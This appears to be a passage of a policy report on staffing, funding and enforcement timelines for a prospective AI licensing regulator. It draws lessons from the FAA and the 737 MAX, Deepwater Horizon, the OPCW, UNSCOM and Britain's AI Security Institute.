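Britain gets around its civil-service pay rules by adding a technical allowance to base pay. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026), a job advert from August, lists a top salary of £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 allowance. The allowance nearly doubles base pay without changing the civil-service grade. The institute already had about 90 technical staff a year earlier, so its recruitment approach seems to work. It also offers access to unreleased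 models and plenty of computing time, which may matter as much to researchers as money.

Security vetting limits who can apply. Candidates for that job should normally have lived in Britain for five years, and a further check typically requires around ten. Many AI researchers move between countries and wouldn't qualify.

A better pay scale can't help the American centre, CAISSI, recruit while it has no vacancies. On 30 September 2026, its careers page listed six teams, and none of them was hiring.

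The largest American experiment with short terms of service is Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to bring 1,000 early-career technologists into federal agencies for two years. By May it had hired about 200, but only about 10 had started work. By mid-November about 500 had started, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An Energy Department official blamed the slow start on lengthy onboarding, and an official at another agency blamed it on the legal preference for veterans.

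Tech Force recruited five hundred engineers in under a year, which is respectable, though only half its goal. But the government had lost more than 16,500 IT workers since President Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*, so the programme has replaced about 3% of them. It also recruits early-career engineers for general technology work, and few of them could lead the review of a frontier model. A defence branch of the programme seeks more experienced people and pays $125,776 to $197,200 for terms of up to four years, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent* (2026).

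Short terms suit people who wouldn't give up an industry career for good. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the American centre should recruit testers for "tours of duty", as FedScoop reported. But short terms also increase turnover. With two-year terms, a team of 130 would have to replace 65 people a year, and if each newcomer needed six months of vetting and training, the team would lose a quarter of its working time. Even the OPCW's seven-year limit drives experienced inspectors away, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

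There is also a conflict of interest. OpenAI and xAI are among Tech Force's partner companies, which nominate their own employees for temporary service and plan to offer jobs to people who leave the programme. This does little harm if the recruits modernise a payroll system, but a licence reviewer who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy the company. The government could ban reviewers from working for the companies they reviewed, say for a year, but that would deter some of the people the government most wants to recruit.

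Secondments, in which another employer lends staff, have similar limits. IFP suggests borrowing people from other agencies and outside institutions as a stopgap, but thinks this wouldn't be enough for even a small version of the American centre. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that most of the expertise needed in an AI security crisis is outside government, and examines how to call on it. Outside experts could be extremely useful for a few weeks in an emergency, but reviewing licences is permanent work.

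### How a regulator ends up trusting the firm

Regulatory deference means accepting a firm's own tests or judgement because the regulator can't check them itself. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to break into a test network. The developer chose the network, kept the logs and decided how much computing time the model could use, and each choice affects the result. In March 2026, for instance, Britain's AI Security Institute published evidence that models succeed more often at hacking tasks when testers give them more computing time.

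An experienced reviewer would ask for a longer test, but a less experienced one may accept the report because every figure in it is true. The developer's staff might know that the model did much better with other tools, and they can leave this out without lying if nobody asks about those tools.

Deadlines make a regulator's lack of expertise a bigger problem. A reviewer who demands another test has to explain the delay to the company and to her own managers, which is hard if she has only a vague sense that something is missing. Approving the application takes less work and less confidence.

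Nobody in this example has lobbied or bribed anyone. The reviewer may be honest, and the developer may sincerely believe that its model is safe. Rules about gifts and meetings would therefore achieve little, but a few more good engineers could help a lot. One way to tell deference from political pressure is to ask what the regulator's experts knew. If they understood the danger and their managers overruled them, that suggests political pressure, and the managers could have overruled a larger team too.

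### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft.

The FAA lets selected Boeing employees check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. At the time of the crashes there were roughly 1,500 of these delegates, and about 45 people worked in the FAA office that supervised Boeing, so each would have had to follow the work of about 33 delegates. (By 2024 there were about 1,000 delegates, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*.)

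Boeing knew things about MCAS that the FAA didn't. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA and had no legal duty to, according to a 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2016 one of the delegates had also raised concerns with Boeing colleagues, but not with the FAA, about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, the two problems at the centre of the crashes.

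Boeing also didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn closer scrutiny, so the FAA's engineers had less reason to ask about it. They didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so following that process was not enough to expose the danger.

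Limited resources explain only part of this. The House committee's staff also described FAA managers overruling their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and blamed Boeing's race to compete with Airbus. Even after the crashes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced FAA tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. More engineers could have helped the FAA understand MCAS earlier, but would not have stopped managers from siding with Boeing.

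Congress responded with a law that gave the FAA more control over the delegates. The agency would interview and approve each of them, according to The Hill's *FAA raises concerns over engineers appointed by Boeing for airplane certification*. In November 2021, it told Boeing that some delegates lacked relevant experience and that the panels choosing them had often included the candidate's own manager and mentor, according to HeraldNet's *FAA says Boeing is appointing people lacking expertise to oversee airplane certification*.

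Later reviews suggest that the reforms have only partly worked. After Boeing employees, including delegates, questioned whether they could report safety concerns without retaliation, an expert panel made 53 recommendations in a report the FAA published. The Office of Senator Cantwell (2024) said that Boeing's restructuring had reduced the opportunity for retaliation but that interference continued. In October 2024, the inspector general judged the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems "not effective" (DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024). Production is separate from design certification, but the FAA oversees both.

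### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed eleven people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. An Interior Department review board later reported that the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf. Nearly half of the inspectors who answered the board's survey said they hadn't had enough training, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

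The agency left many details of drilling safety to the industry. It had written many of the American Petroleum Institute's technical standards into its own rules, although the institute is also the industry's lobby group. Where the standards had gaps, the companies' engineers decided what to do.

Hours before the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon crew ran a negative-pressure test and misread a warning as a pass. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that federal rules neither required the test nor explained how to carry it out. BP had also asked the regulator to approve an unusual plan for closing the well, and the regulator approved it the same day. A better reviewer might not have stopped the accident, but might have asked what would count as a failed test.

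The agency also had a conflict of interest, because it collected billions of dollars a year in oil and gas revenue while it was supposed to restrain drilling. Some employees in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from oil companies. The commission also blamed poor management at BP and its contractors and years of political resistance to tougher rules.

The government then abolished the agency and gave revenue collection and safety to separate offices. New rules required negative-pressure tests and checks by independent engineers, and Congress allowed higher pay for some specialists. These changes dealt with both the conflict of interest and the lack of expertise.

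### Ireland's data protection regulator

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, Google, TikTok and other technology companies for the whole European Union, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. By the end of 2022 it had nearly 200 staff. EU law makes companies assess the risks of their own data processing first, and other countries' regulators mostly leave Ireland to investigate these companies.

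The main complaint about Ireland's Data Protection Commission was that it decided slowly and leniently. In 2021 an Irish parliamentary committee urged it to put enforcement ahead of guidance. In December 2020 the Commission proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. The European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, intervened, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In July 2022 the Commission proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. The Board disagreed, and in 2023 the Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion.

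These two cases are weak evidence that having too few experts is dangerous. Other regulators read the same files and reached tougher conclusions, so the disagreement was mostly about law and the right size of a fine. Critics suspect that Ireland is reluctant to upset companies that matter greatly to its economy, though the Commission denies being soft on them. Extra staff could have sped up the Commission's cases, and Ireland has since given it more staff and more than one commissioner. But the outcomes in these two cases changed because a second body had the power to overrule the Commission.

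### Who checks an AI company's tests?

AI regulation already relies heavily on the companies it regulates. The EU's AI Act lets providers assess most systems themselves before putting them on the market. Under a Code of Practice, frontier developers choose the tests they consider "appropriate" and justify their choice. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that this flexibility helps the rules keep up with technology but makes them harder to enforce. A reviewer can't object to a developer's choice of tests without knowing what the alternatives were.

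The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 full-time staff, but it has 38. METR, which does only a narrow part of the job, has about 30 testers. Paying them all salaries in its technical range would cost $6 million to $10.2 million a year. By comparison, the American centre's whole appropriation is $10 million.

Some states want private auditors to fill this gap. Illinois's AI law requires audits, and California plans to register and license auditors. An outside auditor should be more independent than a Boeing delegate, who worked for the company under review. But there are only about 5 to 10 frontier developers, so an auditor that offends one could lose a tenth to a fifth of its possible clients.

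Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can read logs during training, watch how staff use unreleased models and talk to the engineers who ran the tests. This does much to solve the problem of questions that nobody thinks to ask. At Boeing, for example, an evaluator working near the flight simulator might have heard about the 10-second reaction.

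But an evaluator who knows the company can restrict or end this access may avoid asking for too much. People who spend years among a company's staff also tend to adopt its view of which risks are serious. If the regulator picked the evaluators, moved them between companies every year or two and received their reports directly, they would be much more like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

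### When delegation can work

There is a good argument for delegation. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could, and American aviation had an excellent safety record for years while the FAA relied on them. Replacing 1,000 delegates with federal employees would cost about $342 million a year at the NRC's rate per employee, and many of the new employees would come from Boeing anyway. In AI, where expertise is even scarcer, a regulator that refused outside help would have to review models slowly or badly.

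The reliability of an audit depends a lot on who pays the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own environmental auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the payment rule alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring whether a model is dangerous. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them and to whether anyone checks their work.

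The regulator therefore has to be able to repeat tests, although it needn't repeat them all. Suppose an audit contains 200 test results, 10 of which are false. If officials rerun 20 chosen at random, they have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one false result. They need the same version of the model, enough computing time and a small team that can run the tests without the developer's help. The EU AI Office's plan for obtaining computing power is unclear, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, while Britain's institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

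Repeating a company's tests won't reveal a test that the audit left out, and penalties for false statements won't either, unless the law also requires companies to report bad results without being asked. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, but no rule had required it to hand over the simulator result. An AI licensing law could require developers to register each safety test before they run it and submit all the results, including those from tests they abandoned. Hiding a bad result would then be an offence in itself, and a single employee with a copy of the logs could prove it.

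## How quickly have new agencies become able to enforce?

New agencies have taken from two months to more than five years to get from a legal mandate to a first inspection or enforcement action. The fast ones took over existing staff or borrowed experts, while several of the slow ones first had to work out what their inspectors would do. An AI licensing body that wants to rerun developers' tests would need people who can do it, and most of them work elsewhere today. It would plausibly need between 16 months and five years to get its full technical team working, though it could take its first enforcement action well before that.

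### Eleven start-ups

The table gives the same types of dates for each agency. The mandate date is when a law, treaty or government decision gave the agency its task. For treaties, the table uses the signing date, because countries often take years to bring a treaty into force.

| Agency | Mandate | Opened | First inspection or enforcement action | Planned staffing reached | Early headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
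| IAEA | October 1956 | 1957 | About 1962 (over 5 years) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | July 1970 | December 1970 | December 1970 (5 months) | Mostly at opening | More than 4,000 |
| NRC | October 1974 | January 1975 | January 1975 (3 months) | Mostly at opening | About 2,000 |
| UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) | April 1991 | April 1991 | June 1991 (2 months) | Unclear | About a dozen at headquarters in 1991 |
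| OPCW | January 1993 | February 1993, as a preparatory commission | June 1997 (53 months) | After 1997 | 350 in December 1997 |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | November 2001 | November 2001 | April 2002 (5 months) | November 2002 | More than 40,000 screeners |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | July 2010 | July 2011 | July 2012 (24 months) | About 2013 | Nearly 1,000 in late 2012 |
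| European Commission's online-platform team | November 2022 | 2023 | December 2023 (13 months) | Unclear | More than 100 in 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute | April 2023, as a taskforce | No enforcement powers; published model tests in May 2024 | Unclear | About 250 in August 2025 |
| Ofcom's online-safety staff | October 2023 | Already existed | April 2025 (18 months) | Mostly before the law | About 350 in 2023 |
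| EU AI Office | August 2024 | Early 2024 | August 2026 (24 months) | By August 2026 | 145 in August 2026 |

These first actions differ a lot. The NRC ordered reactors to shut down, whereas the EU AI Office sent companies questions. The dates therefore mark when an agency began to use its powers, which can be years before it used them well.

### Taking over people who already do the job

The EPA and the NRC could enforce quickly because most of their staff had been doing the same work right up until the agencies opened. President Nixon assembled the EPA from parts of several departments, and the laws it would enforce against polluters already existed. Eight days after it opened, its head gave Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit 180 days to stop polluting their waters.

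The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress had split up because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Because it inherited these staff, the NRC was able to order 23 reactors to shut down within its first two weeks so that their operators could look for cracked pipes.

Inherited staff also bring their old habits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission found serious faults in the NRC's organisation and attitudes. Congress had created the agency five years earlier, partly to correct such faults.

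The CFPB, which protects customers of banks and lenders, inherited less. It took over some examiners from older bank regulators and hired most of its other staff itself, on a pay scale above the ordinary civil service's. In its first public enforcement action, two years after the law passed, it ordered the bank Capital One to refund about $140 million to customers and pay a $25 million penalty. Senate opposition added to the delay by leaving the bureau without a director until January 2012, and without one it couldn't use its new powers over lenders that weren't banks.

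An AI regulator could have the same trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed the head of the American AI centre four days into his tenure, Transformer reported. The centre is the only obvious place from which an American licensing body could inherit staff, and it has at most about 80 people.

### Four years of preparation for the chemical inspectors

The OPCW started inspecting about a month after its treaty came into force on 29 April 1997, but a preparatory commission had been working in The Hague since February 1993. The *Final Report* (Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, 1997) describes how groups of experts worked on procedures for each kind of site, from weapons stores to chemical plants. The commission also bought about 15,000 items of equipment, opened a laboratory and drafted the rules that the first meeting of member countries would adopt. Its budgets totalled about 146 million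 guilders, roughly $80 million at the exchange rates of the time.

Many new agencies don't know when to start hiring because they don't know when the law will take effect. The commission solved this problem by tying its hiring to the 65th ratification of the treaty, which would bring the treaty into force 180 days later. That ratification, on 31 October 1996, automatically released an extra budget of 30.4 million guilders and raised the number of authorised posts from 123 to 229. By mid-April 1997 the commission had filled 175 of them.

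In January 1997, 148 trainee inspectors for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began a 20-week course, and 135 completed it. Seven countries, including China, Germany and Japan, let them practise at real facilities. The OPCW hired 111 of them on the day the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The other 24 came from countries that hadn't yet ratified it, and 14 of them joined later that year.

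By the end of December the inspectors had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). They had met the treaty's deadlines for all 34 declared weapons factories that needed a visit. They had also averaged 68 days on site in seven months, equivalent to 117 a year, so the hundred field days per inspector assumed earlier for a compute cap may be less optimistic than the IAEA's record suggests. (Much of that time went on continuous monitoring at American plants that were destroying weapons, which involves less travel than visiting a new site every week.)

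Even so, four years of preparation left a lot undone. The commission decided everything by consensus, and it handed over a long list of issues its members couldn't agree on. Its planners had also expected countries to declare 950 plants handling the second most dangerous class of chemicals, but countries declared 265. The numbers for two broader categories of chemical plant were also about a quarter of what the planners expected. Some member countries attributed the shortfall mainly to missing and incomplete declarations, while others thought some governments had underestimated how many of their plants they had to declare. The OPCW didn't have enough data to settle the question.

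An AI body should expect gaps of this size between its estimates and what companies declare, whether it is counting small data centres or model updates that need a review. It might also have trouble with a chip registry. When the OPCW compared countries' declared exports with other countries' declared imports, it couldn't reconcile 91% of the transfers of that same class of chemicals. Serial numbers would make chips easier to match than drums of chemicals, but only if both parties report them.

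Late contributions from many countries also delayed the OPCW, which put off hiring and buying equipment over the summer. When the money arrived, its recruitment and purchasing offices had too few staff to spend it. According to an interview by the Stanley Center, the OPCW ended the year with 41% of its budget unspent and 350 of its 405 posts filled, and it planned to have 476 posts in 1998. A new AI regulator would benefit from hiring recruiters and contract officers before engineers.

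### Sixty-seven days to the first inspection in Iraq

The UN Security Council ordered the creation of UNSCOM on 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no preparatory commission. According to its *Chronology of Main Events*, the agreement on inspectors' rights took effect on 14 May and the first chemical inspection began on 9 June, 67 days after the Council's order.

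UNSCOM managed this with about a dozen officers and experts at headquarters. The *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, explains that governments lent the inspectors and usually kept paying their salaries. Many inspectors came from national defence laboratories or had advised diplomats negotiating the chemical weapons treaty. Governments also lent aircraft, laboratories, doctors and surveillance images. Teams trained in Bahrain for a few days to a week and then flew to Iraq.

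No international inspection system existed for these weapons. UNSCOM borrowed what it could from IAEA practice, earlier UN investigations of chemical attacks and mock inspections that some governments had run. The first teams worked out detailed procedures on the spot, which later teams used as templates. This is a good precedent for starting to inspect AI data centres before the inspection procedures are complete.

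Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, which helped the inspectors a great deal. Its government still kept UNSCOM's helicopters out for three months and held one nuclear team in a car park for four days. But UNSCOM had a legal right to go anywhere without notice, which no frontier AI power is likely to accept in peacetime.

Borrowing experts also caused problems that grew over time. Until 1993, experts lent by governments often stayed for only a few months to a year, and most visiting inspectors took part in only one or two inspections, so UNSCOM kept losing knowledge of Iraq's programmes when they left. It was also hard to show that people on a government's payroll answered only to the UN. Iraq alleged that UNSCOM was serving other purposes, and the distrust this created contributed to the breakdown of 1998. The next commission employed most of its inspectors directly and made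 all of them complete a training course.

By June 1994, UNSCOM had grown to 133 people, with 41 in its chairman's office, 23 in Bahrain and 69 in Baghdad, according to the United Nations. It paid for much of its early work with frozen Iraqi assets. This emergency money let it start quickly, but by October 1996 its chairman was warning that it might have to begin shutting down in January.

### Hiring quickly and enforcing well

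The TSA, which screens air passengers in the United States, hired faster than any other agency discussed here. Congress created it two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave it one year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. It met the deadline with more than 40,000 screeners in place. The law exempted it from many ordinary civil-service rules, a contractor handled recruitment, and the screeners needed only about 40 hours of training in the classroom and 60 at the checkpoint.

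The recruitment contract cost $741 million, though officials had first expected $104 million. The agency put many screeners to work before finishing their background checks, and later dismissed more than a thousand. In 2004 the inspector general of its parent department told Congress that federal screeners performed about as poorly in covert tests as the private screeners still working at a few airports. After two and a half years, the agency had its staff and legal powers, but its screeners still missed too many weapons.

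The OPCW had a similar weakness that its headcount didn't show. In 1997, its inspectors carried no analytical equipment of their own on any inspection. When they took samples at weapons sites, they used the inspected country's instruments, and their reference database covered less than 10% of the compounds they might need to identify. This did little harm in countries that cooperated, but it would have mattered much more if a country had been cheating. An AI inspector who relied on a data centre's own monitoring software would be in a similar position.

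UNSCOM took more than four years from its first inspection to learn the scope of Iraq's biological weapons programme. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no such programme. Inspectors were in the country from that summer, and by December 1994 they had voiced their suspicions to the Security Council. But Iraq revealed the programme's scope only in August 1995, after the general who had run its weapons industries defected. Iraq also admitted in March 1992 that it had failed to declare over 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 missiles, which it said it had already destroyed in secret.

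UNSCOM was good at inspecting declared sites almost from the start. To find what Iraq was hiding, it had to conduct more interviews, document searches and computer examinations, and it needed people who had followed the subject for years. A compute-cap inspectorate would probably develop in the same order. It might be counting declared chips within months but remain poor at finding hidden ones for much longer.

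### Online safety and AI

Recent digital regulators had plenty of warning, and several hired staff before their powers began. The British government chose Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, as its online-safety regulator in 2020. By the time Parliament passed the law in October 2023, Ofcom had around 350 people working on online safety. It couldn't enforce the main duties until March 2025, because it first had to consult on codes of practice and get them through Parliament. It opened its first investigation the next month and imposed its first fine, £20,000 on the message board 4chan, in October 2025.

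The European Commission was quicker to open a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It began formal proceedings against X in December 2023, 13 months after the law came into force, but took another two years to issue its first fine, of €120 million. More staff might have shortened those two years, but companies have a right to see the evidence against them and reply, and a regulator that rushes this step may lose in court.

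The AI Act gave the EU AI Office a similar head start, since the Office's powers over general-purpose models began two years after the law. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Office had 125 staff in late 2025 against a goal of 140. It had 145 in August 2026, so it met the goal roughly when its powers took effect, a decent result given its slow recruitment and low pay. But only 38 of the 145 work on AI safety, and a target for frontier-model experts would have been harder to reach.

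Britain's AI institute is the best evidence on how fast a government can hire people who can test frontier AI models. The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million and a chair from the technology industry, who later said that the department had only one full-time researcher with frontier AI experience when he arrived in June 2023. About 26 months later the institute had roughly 90 technical staff, a net gain of about 3.4 a month. The CFPB gained around 37 people a month over its first 26 months, but it could recruit from tens of thousands of bank examiners, lawyers and analysts. People who can test frontier models are much rarer.

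At the other extreme, the IAEA had two early problems that hiring more inspectors could not have fixed. It had a building and a staff in 1957 but no agreed inspection methods. Its member countries disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be, and its board adopted a first set of safeguards rules only in 1961. The agency also had little to inspect, because the United States preferred to do its own checks on the reactors it exported.

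### The agencies that never started

All 11 agencies in the table opened, which makes them a biased sample of proposed agencies. Failed plans leave few records and rarely appear in comparisons like this one. American consumer groups, for instance, campaigned through most of the 1970s for a consumer protection agency, and the House of Representatives voted it down in 1978. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, and the treaty still has no inspectorate.

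The organisation for the nuclear test-ban treaty is operating but can't yet do its full job. Countries signed the treaty in 1996, and a preparatory commission opened in Vienna the following year. It now has about 300 staff and has finished most of a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. It has also trained inspectors and held a large practice inspection in Jordan in 2014. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Until then, nobody can order an on-site inspection.

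This organisation prepared at least as thoroughly as the OPCW, but after 30 years it has carried out no inspections. Preparation shortens the time between a mandate taking effect and the first inspection, but does little to make the mandate take effect sooner.

The Security Council created UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, in December 1999. UNMOVIC trained inspectors from more than 50 countries while Iraq refused to let them in. At first it also couldn't enter Iraq's "presidential sites", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Inspections resumed in November 2002, 35 months after the mandate, when the Security Council had strengthened UNMOVIC's powers and the United States was threatening war.

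For the ten agencies in the table with enforcement or inspection powers, the median time from mandate to first action is about 16 months. Adding UNMOVIC, which took 35 months, and the test-ban organisation, which never reached a first action, raises the median to 21 months. Other cases are also missing, so the true median is probably higher still. An international AI body seems much more likely than a domestic one to start late or never.

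### How long an AI body might take

For a domestic licensing body, the time until its technical team is complete is roughly:

months = set-up + (people needed − people taken over) ÷ net hires a month + training

The starting estimate for an agency to enforce AI licensing and compute caps included about 130 inspectors and reviewers. The fast and middle cases assume, probably generously, that 50 technical staff transfer from the existing American centre and other agencies. A net gain of 3.5 people a month is close to what Britain has achieved, and the fast case assumes twice that rate. Training takes five months, about as long as the OPCW's course.

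| | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up before hiring starts | None; done before the law takes effect | 6 months | 18 months |
| Technical staff taken over | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Net hires a month | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Time spent hiring | 11 months | 23 months | 37 months |
| Training of the last recruits | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| **Full technical team** | **16 months** | **34 months** | **5 years** |
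| First enforcement action | 2–5 months | 1–2 years | About 5 years |

The last row comes from the agencies themselves. UNSCOM, the NRC, the EPA and the TSA all acted within about five months. The CFPB and the European and British digital regulators took one to two years, and the IAEA took more than five years.

In the fast case, Congress would have to exempt the agency from ordinary pay and hiring rules, fund it at once and let it draft licence criteria before the law took effect. Congress would probably do all three only in an emergency, and the TSA's experience suggests how the hiring might go wrong. The middling case looks most likely if a licensing law passes in a fairly normal way. The slow case would follow if the agency were built from nothing and had the kind of trouble the CFPB had with its director.

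Taking over staff saves more time than it may seem to. At Britain's rate, 50 people amount to 14 months of hiring. If the body took over no one but everything else in the middling case stayed the same, it would need four years. (Moving them would leave the American centre short of testers, though, unless it became part of the new body.)

A global compute cap would need more inspectors, but many of them could have more common skills. A course the size of the OPCW's trains about 135 inspectors in 20 weeks. Training the 640 to 1,565 inspectors estimated for data centres above 10 MW would take five to 12 such courses, or about two to four and a half years if they ran one after another. Running three courses at a time would cut this to between nine months and a year and a half, but there would then be a shortage of instructors and of data centres willing to host practice inspections.

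Those times exclude the work of deciding what to teach. The chemical inspectors' course drew on four years of work on procedures, and the equivalent work for AI has barely begun. The MIRI agreement doesn't provide for a preparatory body that could do that work before its 120 days begin, but governments could set one up without agreeing to a cap. The OPCW's preparatory commission cost about $80 million over four years, which is less than Britain's AI institute now spends in a year.

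## Do the budgets of technology regulators last?

An agency can lose in months many of the experts it spent years hiring, even if its budget is steady. The NRC raises about 84% of its budget from the companies it regulates, yet it had a net loss of about 500 employees in two years. The American AI centre has received the same appropriation for three years in a row, but in 2026 it lost two directors and the administration stopped it from publishing its findings. Some ways of funding a regulator protect its income fairly well but do much less to protect its freedom to reach conclusions that the government or industry dislikes.

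### Who can cut the money, and how fast

| Source of money | Who can cut it | How quickly | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Congress, or a president who withholds the money | Within a year; a president can act within weeks | US AI centre, CISA |
| Fees from regulated firms | Congress, which still sets a spending limit every year | Within a year | NRC, FDA |
| Transfers outside the annual budget | Congress, by changing the law, or an agency head who doesn't ask for the money | One law, or one quarter | CFPB |
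| Multi-year settlement | The government of the day | Usually at the next spending review | UK AI Security Institute |
| Member-state dues | Any large contributor that pays late | At once | IAEA, OPCW |

Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its annual appropriation. The office advised members on scientific questions, with under 200 staff and about $22 million a year. Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, promised to shrink Congress's bureaucracy, and left the office out of the next budget. It closed on 29 September, less than 11 months after the election. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so a statute alone wouldn't guarantee an AI regulator's survival.

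A president can also shrink an agency without waiting for a new budget. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November 2026 than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's report on a congressional hearing. Many of those who left had accepted offers to resign. Six days after the hearing, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, would hire over 400 more and no longer had to follow the usual hiring limits. Even if CISA makes all the planned hires, it will still have about 400 to 600 fewer people than in January 2025, depending on whether the hearing's figure already included the 200.

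Rebuilding an AI testing team could take longer, because there are far fewer candidates. Britain's institute gained 3.4 technical staff a month, and at that rate replacing 40 people would take about a year.

### The American AI centre since 2023

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and no law required it to exist. President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, but kept the institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and told it to concentrate on American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

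The administration intervened much more in 2026. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason and named Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent organisation, as the centre's acting director, Financial Express reported. In May the department deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the centre had to stop publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

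Control of the centre was also moving to the White House. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help run it. Under the administration's October plan, the three senior officials moving to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a story in The Information that Reuters summarised. By November, officials at the centre, now called CAISSI, had been told to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

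Being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and the centre had little influence on the government's biggest AI decisions when it was further away. But testers may find it harder to report a danger when their managers have already decided to release a model, and outsiders can't check findings that nobody publishes.

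None of this shows up in the appropriation, which stayed at $10 million. H.R. 9363 would write the centre into law, which Transformer expects would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The law could also set a fixed term for the director and require the centre to publish its assessments, with exceptions for security. These two rules would address what went wrong in 2026 more directly than the extra $10 million a year in the bill.

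### Britain's change of government

Britain's institute has fared much better after a change of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it in 2023. Labour took over in July 2024, kept the institute, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and let it continue to grow.

The Treasury sets British departments' budgets for several years at a time in spending reviews. The June 2025 review fixed day-to-day budgets until spring 2029, so the institute's department can plan further ahead than an American agency. But the institute has no statute of its own, and ministers could move its money elsewhere.

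The new government did cut other AI spending, cancelling £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024 because the Conservatives had announced them without budgeting for them. These included an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, which the government revived in 2025. The institute survived largely because both parties wanted it, so nobody knows whether it would survive under a government that didn't want it.

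### What fees protected at the NRC

The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover approximately all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). In the NRC's working papers for that year, the budget was $971.5 million and the exclusions were $152.1 million, so industry owed $819.4 million, or 84% of the budget.

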